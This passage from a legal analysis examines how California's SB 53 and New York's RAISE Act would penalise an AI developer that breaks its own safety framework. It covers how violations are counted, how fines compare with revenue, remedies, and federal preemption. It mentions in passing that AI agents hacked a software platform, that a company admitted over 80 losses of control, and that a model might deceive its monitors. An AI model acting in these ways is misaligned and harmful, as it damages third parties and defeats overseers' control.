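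| What the court counts | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Each model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Each broken sentence | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| Each day of sales under the old promise | 5 | $5 million | $13 million | $18 million |

The New York figures apply only if the second violation in a single lawsuit already counts as "subsequent". If it doesn't, New York's figures are the same as California's.

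Counting each decision as one violation seems the most natural reading, because a company that ignores three sentences of its framework in one launch has arguably failed to comply with it once. A prosecutor could reply that ignoring three safeguards should bring a larger fine than ignoring one, but a court could allow for that when it judges severity, up to the maximum fine.

Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the maximum fine the most. If the company left the promise on its website and sold the model for a year, the maximum would be $365 million in California and almost $1.1 billion in New York. A daily count is harder to argue for in New York because the drafters wrote a daily penalty elsewhere in the same article, $1,000 "for each day" a company fails to register, but did not write one for broken frameworks. New York's data-breach law, also in the General Business Law,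 specifies what is counted too. It sets a fine of up to $20 for each failure to notify someone, with a total limit of $250,000.

The state could more easily prove several violations if the company also hid what it had done. Suppose the company omits the failed expert test from its transparency report and announces that the safeguards held. It has then broken its framework, published a noncompliant report and made a false statement, and both statutes list these failures separately. The maximum fine rises to $3 million in California and, on the broader reading of "subsequent", $7 million in New York. The combined maximum is then $10 million, compared with $2 million if the company breaks its promise openly.

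### How California courts have counted

California courts have counted violations much more finely under two consumer laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law, which allow up to $2,500 per violation. A trial court fined Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon nearly $344 million over misleading instructions and marketing for pelvic mesh implants. It counted 153,351 violations of the first law and 121,844 of the second, at $1,250 each (Justia, *California v. Johnson & Johnson*). The American Tort Reform Association, which urged the US Supreme Court to review the case, complained that the trial court had counted each printed piece of marketing and each brochure as a violation. The state appeal court found one error but upheld more than $300 million of the penalty (Tushnet, 2022, *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*).

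Ashford University's penalty involved even more violations. Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC (2024) 100 Cal.App.5th 485* describes a $22 million award that the trial court calculated at $9 per misleading sales call, which implies about 2.4 million penalties. The appeals court held that the trial court had wrongly included some calls, but it still counted violations by the call.

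A prosecutor could not easily apply this method to SB 53. Both companies had misled people, so each new brochure or call was arguably a new wrong, but a developer can break its framework without saying anything to anyone. SB 53's ceiling per violation is also 400 times as high. If a court counted each user of a model with a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 trillion, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would surely prevent a fine near that size.

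The two cases may be a better guide to how judges set the amount per violation. The Johnson & Johnson court imposed half the maximum for each violation, and the Ashford court imposed less than 0.5% of it. A judge who accepted a high count under SB 53 could also choose a small sum for each violation, so the total fine could still be modest.

California's consumer laws could in some cases produce a larger fine than its AI law. The Johnson & Johnson opinion, quoted in Borel (2022), confirms that conduct breaking both consumer laws can bring separate penalties under each, on top of penalties under other laws. If the developer told 100,000 Californian customers that outside experts had failed to get past its safeguards, the maximum would be $250 million under each consumer law. The state would have to show that the message was likely to deceive the public, which is plausible for a sales email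 but less so for a sentence in a framework that few customers read. California could bring this claim without New York's help.

Neither decision binds a New York court. How a court counts violations matters more in New York than in California, because each extra violation could add $3 million instead of $1 million.

### What makes a violation "subsequent"

New York's act does not define "subsequent" either. The word could cover any violation after the first, even if the Attorney General sues over both at once, or only a violation that happens after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

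The act refers to a "first violation" and a "subsequent violation" without mentioning a judgment, which favours the broader reading. The developer could answer that a heavier penalty for repeat violations is meant for a company that ignored a warning, and that a company has had no warning until it loses a case.

The difference matters for a company that releases models every few months. If it broke a pause commitment in March, July and November 2027 and the first case ended in 2029, the fines for the three breaches would total up to $7 million on the broader reading and up to $3 million on the narrower one. If the company settled the first case without admitting a violation, it might later argue that its next breach was its first. The Attorney General could prevent that argument by insisting on an admission.

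### The fines against a developer's revenue

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its filings allow a comparison between the fines and a developer's revenue. Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2 million in 13 minutes and $4 million in 26 minutes. A run rate can overstate what a company goes on to earn, but the result is similar using the $16.96 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for July to September, when it took in $1 million in about eight minutes and $4 million in about half an hour.

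A fixed maximum fine also becomes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. At that rate, a $1 million fine equaled nearly two hours of revenue.

If the company paused for a month, it would still sell its existing models. It would lose the revenue the new model would have added, along with any customers who left for a rival. That loss would be far less than a month's total revenue, which at the October rate is $6.75 billion, equal to 2,250 New York fines of $3 million each.

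Suppose the pause puts 1% of revenue at stake. A month then costs $67.5 million, which is 34 times the combined maximum fine for a first breach and 17 times the maximum for a repeat. Each hour of pausing costs about $92,000, so California's maximum fine equals the cost of about 11 hours. New York's adds another 11 hours for a first violation, or 32 for a later one. A company that expected to wait a month for better safeguards would still lose far less money by releasing the model and paying both fines.

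These figures hold only if the states always catch the breach and the courts always impose the maximum. If the chance of that is one in ten, the combined expected fine for a first breach in both states is $200,000, or about the cost of a two-hour pause.

The company may have less to lose from a pause than this suggests, because much of its revenue goes to expenses. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports an operating margin of minus 3% for the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about 55% of its revenue. If the lost sales would have had costs in the same proportion, a month's pause would cost about $30 million instead of $67.5 million. That is still 15 times the combined maximum fine for a first breach.

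On the other hand, 1% may be too low. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, which adds about $830 million in monthly revenue, so a pause that cost the company a tenth of one month's growth would put more than 1% at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi links slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. A developer that held back its best model while others released theirs could expect slower growth too. A $4 million fine would match the cost of a month's pause only if the pause put no more than 0.06% of revenue at stake.

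The result would change only if courts counted each day as a separate violation. If a company sold a model for a year in breach of its framework and both states fined it the maximum for every day, it would owe almost $1.5 billion, more than 1% of a year's revenue ($810 million). Even a small chance of that might worry a developer's lawyers, but the California cases suggest that a judge who counted so many violations would impose a much smaller fine for each.

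### Ceilings that grow with the company

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European ceiling on a fine for Anthropic in 2026 would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. The ceiling will be far higher in 2027. Observer puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, and 3% of that alone is about $1 billion. With 1% of revenue at stake, a $1 billion fine would exceed the cost of pausing for more than a year. Even a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws would face a European ceiling of at least $15 million.

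But the Commission would have more to prove. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas neither state's penalty clause mentions the developer's state of mind. It must also find a breach of the AI Act or a failure to cooperate with the Commission's own requests, and breaking a promise to pause isn't automatically either one. When setting the fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what would be proportionate. It also takes into account commitments the company made in codes of practice. The fine could therefore be far below 3%.

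SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to Gluck. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. Even the smaller maximum would have exceeded the $67.5 million cost of a month's pause.

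### Why a small fine might still matter

The best argument for small fines is that companies don't decide whether to obey the law just by weighing the fine against the expected gain. A general counsel who would approve a $2 million expense may refuse to approve an unlawful launch, and directors may be unwilling to overrule that decision.

A court's finding could also alarm customers and investors. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm could hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 0.1% fall would cost its shareholders $1.5 billion, or 375 times the combined maximum fine for a repeat breach.

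The argument holds only if the breach is clear. A general counsel is less likely to object if a defensible reading of the framework allows the launch, as OpenAI claimed one did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Investors would also have to care about the broken promise itself. Anthropic withdrew its main pause commitment in February, and in November it sold its shares at $83, above its initial range. This is weak evidence that investors don't care, because the withdrawal was open and apparently lawful, and they had many other reasons to buy.

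The company would also need to have no lawful way to avoid keeping the promise. But it can rewrite its framework before the launch, so a company that respects the law could delete the promise instead of keeping it. If respect for the law does make a company keep its promise, the RAISE Act adds little, because breaking the promise would already be illegal in California.

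## What a second attorney general adds

If the developer in the biological weapons example breaks its promise in December 2026, only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue it under either law. If it breaks the promise in March 2027, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, can sue too. Her power to sue matters most if California would not have sued over the breach, or if she can ask a court for more than a fine.

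### California's first eleven months

Bonta has brought no publicly known case under SB 53's penalty clause since the law took effect in January 2026. His office has acted against AI companies under other laws. In January he announced an investigation into sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok model. In February he was setting up an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI that month of breaking its own framework, his office would not say whether it was investigating.

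Bonta responded more strongly to the Hugging Face attack, opening a formal investigation. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents more generally. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

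The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. One allegation still comes close to a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models securely and watched them closely. Bonta uses this alleged failure to argue that the assurances were misleading.

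Bonta may have chosen the older laws because SB 53 did not fit the facts well, given that state officials had already concluded that the attack was not a reportable incident. The older laws also offer more remedies. SB 53 itself names only civil penalties, and lawyers dispute whether other California law lets a court order a developer to comply with it. In the OpenAI case, Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Myrow's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, thinks a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Such an order would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million fine.

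The lawsuit shows that California is willing to sue a leading developer, and it took only four months. It is weaker evidence that California would sue over a broken promise that hurt nobody, because the Hugging Face attack had a victim, worldwide publicity and an admission from the company.

### The ASSET Unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November, the day after Bonta sued. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. It is part of the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

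The unit will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, AI-generated performers in advertisements, intimate images shared without consent, and data security, as well as draft policy proposals and give technical help to the rest of the office. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI, and reports that James was still hiring its lawyers in late November. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, so if ASSET starts with a handful of people, one contested case against a large developer could occupy most of them.

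The unit does know the law well. James's office helped draft the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. A specialised team is also more likely than a general consumer bureau to read a framework closely enough to notice that a company has ignored it. If the chatbot cases draw more public complaints, though, the unit may put them ahead of enforcing frameworks that few people have read.

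### An older power to stop illegal business

Section 1427 of the RAISE Act provides only for fines, but Attorney General Letitia James can already seek court orders under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law against anyone who engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business, or in persistent fraud or illegality. She can ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages.

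New York's attorneys general have long used section 63(12) to enforce other laws, including some that give them no right to sue. They could use it to enforce the RAISE Act too. Starting in January, a developer that ignores its own framework will break New York law by that act alone, and section 63(12) gives James a way to stop illegal business conduct.

James would still have to show that the illegality was repeated or persistent. Although the developer in the example made one decision to release one model, section 63(12) counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, and as persistent if it continues. The company sold the model to many customers and kept selling it, so James would have a reasonable argument on both points. The company could reply that the breach was a single missed step before launch and affected no customer in particular. James would have an easier case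 if the company skipped a test and then sold the model for months than if it withdrew the model after two days.

Section 63(12) also covers fraud, which it defines to include a "false promise". A pause commitment that the company never intended to keep would fit that definition. It is less clear whether a promise made sincerely and later broken would. A claim based on illegality avoids this problem, because the duty to comply with a framework does not depend on intent.

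### Whether naming only fines rules out an injunction

A developer would argue that legislators chose fines as the only remedy, and that it would be strange if James could use a general law from the 1950s to seek injunctions when the amendment had just removed that power.

New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *People v. Grasso* (2008). The Attorney General had sued Richard Grasso, a former head of the New York Stock Exchange, over the size of his pay. Some of the claims relied on the state's law on non-profit corporations, which required proof of fault. The court dismissed four others that did not rely on that law and needed no such proof, because the Attorney General could not use them to get around the conditions the legislature had set.

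James has two good answers. First, the claims that failed in *Grasso* had no statutory basis, whereas section 63(12) is a statute. Second, section 1424 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, provides that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and section 63(12) was already law when the legislature wrote that.

The developer could argue that section 1424 only preserves remedies for breaking other laws. If a model's release also broke a consumer law, James could still seek an order under that law, but she could not get one for breaking the RAISE Act alone. This reading is plausible, but it would leave nobody able to enforce the duty to report incidents against smaller developers, because section 1427 provides no fine when they fail to report and section 63(12) would be unavailable too.

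James seems to have the better argument, mainly because section 1424 is broad and the amendment does not expressly make fines the only remedy. No court has considered the question, and a sceptical judge could cite the deletion of the injunction clause as a reason to rule against her.

### What an order to comply would achieve

Suppose James learns of the failed expert test and goes to court on 17 March, two days after the release. The earliest hearing on the usual notice would be 22 March. On 20 March the company deletes the promise from its framework. If the judge then orders the company to comply with its framework, the company can do so and keep selling the model.

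James would need a more specific order, such as one to withdraw the model until outside experts had tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The company would object that it was free to drop that promise, so a court should not enforce it. It could also argue that no further violation is possible now that the promise is deleted, citing *People v. Greenberg* (2016). In that case, New York's highest court did not require the Attorney General to prove irreparable harm to get an injunction under section 63(12), but did look for a reasonable likelihood that the violations would continue. James could reply that the company is still selling a model it released illegally, and that deleting the promise should not let it keep the benefit of that release.

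The *Greenberg* decision may help her more in recovering money. The court held that section 63(12) allows disgorgement, which makes a defendant give up what it gained from its misconduct. If the company released its model a month too early, it gained roughly what it would have lost by pausing, which is about $30 million after costs, using the earlier figures for a company of Anthropic's size. If the company expected a state always to recover that gain, it would lose most of its financial reason to break the promise. But a court would have to estimate how much revenue came from the early release, and the company would dispute the calculation.

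A settlement could protect a pause commitment better than a verdict. New York's Attorney General can accept a formal written assurance from a developer instead of suing it, and if the developer later breaks the assurance, that is initial proof that it broke the underlying law. James could insist that the developer keep its expert test for five years, or give 90 days' notice before weakening any promise. If she had a judge enter those terms as an order, breaking them would be contempt of court, and the developer could not delete its pause commitment. The developer would probably agree only if it feared losing the case.

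These powers are potentially New York law's strongest contribution to enforcing a promise after a developer breaks it, but how much they add to California's is uncertain. Bonta is already seeking an injunction and the surrender of profits from OpenAI under his state's general business law. If a California court lets him do the same over a breach of SB 53, James's powers would provide a second route to the same remedies.

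### Promises made to investors and customers

James also has two powers under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, that do not depend on the RAISE Act. She can sue over false or misleading statements made in selling securities in or from the state, and in a civil case she does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. She can also compel testimony before deciding whether to sue.

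James would need a misleading statement, a sale of securities, and proof that a reasonable investor would have thought the statement important. She would have a strong case if the developer's share prospectus repeated its promise about outside experts and its executives had already decided to ignore that promise when the company sold the shares. If they made that decision six months after the sale, the prospectus would have been accurate when investors relied on it, and James would have to find a later sale or a later false statement.

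New York's case against ExxonMobil shows how difficult such claims can be. The Attorney General accused the company of telling investors it used one set of figures for the future cost of climate regulation while using lower ones internally. The alleged conduct resembles that of a developer that publishes one safety rule and follows another. After about three years of investigation and a trial, a judge ruled in December 2019 that the state had not proved that Exxon misled any reasonable investor about something important.

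The other power comes from section 349 of the General Business Law, which bans deceptive business practices. Traditionally, the Attorney General has had to show that a practice was aimed at consumers and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. Again, she does not have to prove intent. She can seek an injunction, restitution and penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. If the developer emailed 10,000 customers in New York to say its safeguards had held, and a court counted each email as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. As under California's consumer laws, a promise that appears only in a framework is a weaker basis for a claim.

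Since February 2026, an amended section 349 has also let the Attorney General challenge unfair practices, including those likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This could in principle cover the release of a dangerous model even if the company had never promised to hold it back. The RAISE Act no longer covers such releases. Under section 349, however, a court might not consider deaths "likely" if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody uses a model to kill thousands of people, even though that is a serious risk.

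Mondaq also lists the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a possibility, and James's office has said it would use that law against hacking. The law would be relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not if a developer broke a promise by launching a model and nobody was hurt.

James could use the Martin Act and section 349 even without the RAISE Act, so little of that power comes from that act. It does help her by requiring developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, which give her more statements to check against what they did.

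### Leaving New York

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in ...". Selling a model to one customer in Buffalo would probably meet this condition, even if the developer had closed its New York office. To avoid the act, the developer would have to stop offering its models in the state and make sure that business customers were not running them there.

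Leaving New York would cost a developer far more than the fines. If the state accounted for 3% of its revenue, a company with Anthropic's October run rate would give up about $2.4 billion a year.

The limit applies to each model separately, however, so a developer could withhold a single model from New York instead of leaving the state. The company in the biological weapons example could release its new model everywhere else on 15 March and offer it in New York once outside experts had failed to get past the safeguards. If nobody had developed or used the model in New York, the act would not apply to the March release. The company would still have broken its promise to everyone outside New York, but only California could sue.

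This limit matters more for promises to stop *training*. A model in training has no customers, so New York's law covers it only if the developer builds or runs it partly in the state. Suppose a company promises to halt training if its model starts deceiving its monitors, and trains it in a Texas data centre with staff in San Francisco. If the company broke that promise, New York would have no claim, at least until the company released the model in New York. California's law has no clause requiring that a model be built, released or run in the state.

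In practice, the limit may not help developers much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have offices in New York City, and an engineer in Manhattan who writes training code for a model, or uses it at work before its release, arguably brings that model within the act. A company could keep its New York staff away from a particular model, but that would be inconvenient and would look bad if the reason came out. James would still have to prove where the work took place, which California does not have to do.

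### One lawsuit, two or none

A second attorney general does not necessarily add a second chance of being caught. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each state has a 20% chance of suing over a given breach, and that it always wins and gets the $1 million maximum for a first violation.

| How the states behave | Chance that at least one sues | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|
| California alone | 0.20 | $200,000 |
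| Both, deciding independently | 0.36 | $400,000 |
| Both, always suing together | 0.20 | $400,000 |
| Both, each half as likely to sue because it relies on the other | 0.19 | $200,000 |

If the states decide independently, the chance that neither sues is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the chance of at least one lawsuit is 0.36. If they always act together, New York never catches a breach that California misses, but the company pays two fines instead of one. The expected fine doubles in both cases. In the last row, each state's chance of suing has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, so the second enforcer adds nothing to the expected fine.

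Political scientists have studied the same problem in government agencies. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that overlapping agencies make a system more reliable, as a spare brake does in a car, provided that one can fail without the other failing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that agencies can decide how hard to work. In his mathematical model, several agencies can achieve less than one, because each leaves the effort to the others. He also found that a second agency helps most when the first does not share the goals of whoever set it up.

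California's goals could diverge from those of SB 53's supporters because the state benefits financially from AI companies. They attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A California official might hesitate to ask a court to hold back one of those companies' main products. New York depends less on them, so its attorney general might hesitate less. That advantage is hypothetical so far, because Bonta has been more willing to sue OpenAI over its agents than any other attorney general.

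The two states' lawsuits against Juul, the e-cigarette company, suggest how they might behave when a case is prominent. North Carolina sued Juul first, in May 2019. California followed on 18 November and New York the next day, each in its own courts. In April 2023 they settled together with several other states for $462 million, of which California received $175.8 million and New York $112.7 million. New York brought its own case rather than leaving it to California, but it didn't find any wrongdoing that California had missed. This is close to the third row of the table, where a second attorney general adds little to the chance of a lawsuit but increases the money recovered when there is one.

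State investigations of OpenAI show a looser kind of cooperation. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company through New York's office over its effects on users, among other subjects (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Florida had already sued on its own that month. In October eight states filed separate lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. After the Hugging Face attack, another group of 15 states, which included neither New York nor California, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They cited consumer protection and privacy laws instead of a law on frontier AI.

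States also don't always add their fines together when they settle jointly. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general reached a $183.5 million settlement with the finance company Acima over misleading rental agreements. Most of it went to customers as refunds and lower balances. The states received $1.5 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), or less than $36,000 each if they split it equally. California and New York could settle a framework case for a single sum that might be less than their two maximum fines combined.

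For a clear and well-publicised breach, New York would probably sue alongside California or join its investigation, so its involvement would only slightly raise the chance of at least one lawsuit. New York is more likely to make a difference when California has looked at the evidence and declined to act. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was such a case. The wording was ambiguous, the breach harmed nobody, and no lawsuit followed. New York's attorney general might have read the table differently, but might also have decided that a small new unit should spend its lawyers' time on other cases.

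### What a lawsuit costs besides the fine

A developer under investigation has to search its records, and its executives may have to testify. In the biological weapons example, James would want to know who saw the experts' result, when they saw it, and what they wrote to each other before the launch. Section 63(12) lets her subpoena documents and witnesses before she files a lawsuit. The answers could embarrass the company even if she never proved a violation.

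California's experience shows how far a company can resist at this stage. Bonta complains that his subpoenas produced little, though OpenAI says it cooperated. Even so, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted to him more than 80 losses of control, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Ho says the lawsuit could produce a fuller account, because each side can demand evidence from the other. Myrow adds that the public will learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

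A second investigation would repeat some of this work but could make evasion harder. If the company told California that a test was incomplete and told New York that the model had passed it, the two offices could compare the answers. They could also share the cost of experts.

Losing in one state would make it harder for the company to win in the other. Suppose a California court finds after a trial that the sentence about outside experts was a binding commitment and that the company broke it. New York could ask its own court to treat those points as already decided, and would have a good chance of succeeding because the two laws use nearly the same words. If the company won in California, New York could still argue the points again, because it was not a party to that case. A second state therefore gives the company more to lose from its first trial and more reason to settle before a court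 makes any finding.

These costs depend mainly on whether anyone sues, so New York's effect depends on how independently the two states decide to sue. Suppose a first lawsuit costs the developer $50 million in legal fees, lost customers and executives' time, and a second adds only its fine. With California alone, the expected cost is $10 million plus $200,000 in fines. If New York decides independently, the expected cost rises to $18 million plus $400,000 in fines, nearly all of the increase coming from the greater chance of being sued. If the two states always sue together, New York adds only $200,000 in expected fines.

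If a pause puts 1% of revenue at stake, as assumed earlier, even the larger increase, $8.2 million, is less than the cost of a four-day pause. A lawsuit that led to disgorgement or a court order could cost a developer much more, but a developer planning a launch in early 2027 would have no New York ruling to use in judging how likely that is.

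## Whether both laws could fall together

The comparisons so far assume that both laws stay in force. If SB 53 were no longer in force, the RAISE Act could still require a developer to follow its framework, but only if whatever ended SB 53 did not also end the RAISE Act.

### Threats to one state at a time

California's legislature can repeal SB 53 but has no power over the RAISE Act. Repeal looks unlikely for now, since Governor Newsom's November recommendations would strengthen the law. But he leaves office in January 2027, and California's position could change because the state depends on AI companies for tax revenue.

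An inactive attorney general seems a more likely problem. Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53 when a developer breaks its own framework, so the duty to comply would have little effect if a future attorney general ignored such breaches. New York's Attorney General could still bring a case under the RAISE Act.

A court decision that weakened one law by interpreting its wording would also apply only in that state. For example, California's highest court could decide that a developer's own label determines which document is its framework. SB 53 would then not require OpenAI to keep its promise to halt development of a Critical model, which appears only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. New York's courts could interpret the same words differently.

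Federal officials can also pressure individual states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. A letter would probably have less influence in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislatures, but conditions on federal funding might work better. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's binding agreement not to enforce its AI law. If California accepted such a deal and New York refused, the RAISE Act would remain enforceable.

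### Why an executive order does not displace a state law

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also told the US Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department created it on 9 January 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force's main arguments are that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal.

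The order does not itself override either statute. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it. An executive order mainly directs federal officials. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating prices, routes and services. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so the task force has to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with existing federal law.

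The order also asks agencies to create a conflict between federal and state law. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the commission would first have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI developers. That would be difficult, because its main statute covers communications by wire and radio.

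In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission has that power, the executive order asked it to address state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and neither RAISE nor SB 53 does that.

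Federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling, as Colorado shows. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known. If such a suit led California to weaken SB 53, New York would not have to change the RAISE Act.

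The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, an agreement between the president and leading AI companies, is voluntary and does not displace either state's law. A company that broke its own framework could not defend itself in either state by showing that it had followed the Accord.

### What Congress could do

Congress could override both laws with a single statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Under its blueprint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to consumers. Such a statute would probably end developers' duty to comply with a framework in both states. The states' attorneys general could still use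 consumer protection laws against a developer that lied about its safeguards.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July. Section 9 of the bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas an earlier draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for only three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

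The states would have two arguments for saving their framework duties. First, the bill does not define "new", so California could say that a law in force since January 2026 is not new. Second, the bill defines transparency as the disclosure of information, and following a framework is conduct, so New York could argue that the bill would override the duty to publish a framework but not the duty to comply with it. New York could also cite its law's severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it. A developer would probably win on both points, because the bill has its own duty to comply with a published framework, and its sponsors plainly meant that duty to replace the states' versions.

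If this bill replaced both state laws, a promise to pause might become *more* binding. A large developer would have to undergo an annual independent audit and could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. If the company in the biological weapons example sold its model for 30 days in breach of its framework, and a court treated the breach as continuing, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. On the earlier assumptions, a month's pause would cost a company of Anthropic's size about the same amount after expenses. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal duty. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had never promised to pause.

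A federal law that displaced the state laws without replacing them would be much worse for pause commitments, but the November elections made such a law less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even before the elections, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. It still would, because to pass a law Democrats will need either President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities, which they lack.

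The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, which she calls "floor preemption". Obernolte has not endorsed the change, and Trahan has not released the full text.

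A federal floor could affect the two states' laws differently. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, and courts compared state laws with the federal one provision by provision, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not. If courts compared whole statutes instead, both laws might be preempted, because neither requires audits or sets a daily fine for breaking a framework. The two states' framework duties are so similar that they would probably both survive or both be preempted under either method.

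### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted.

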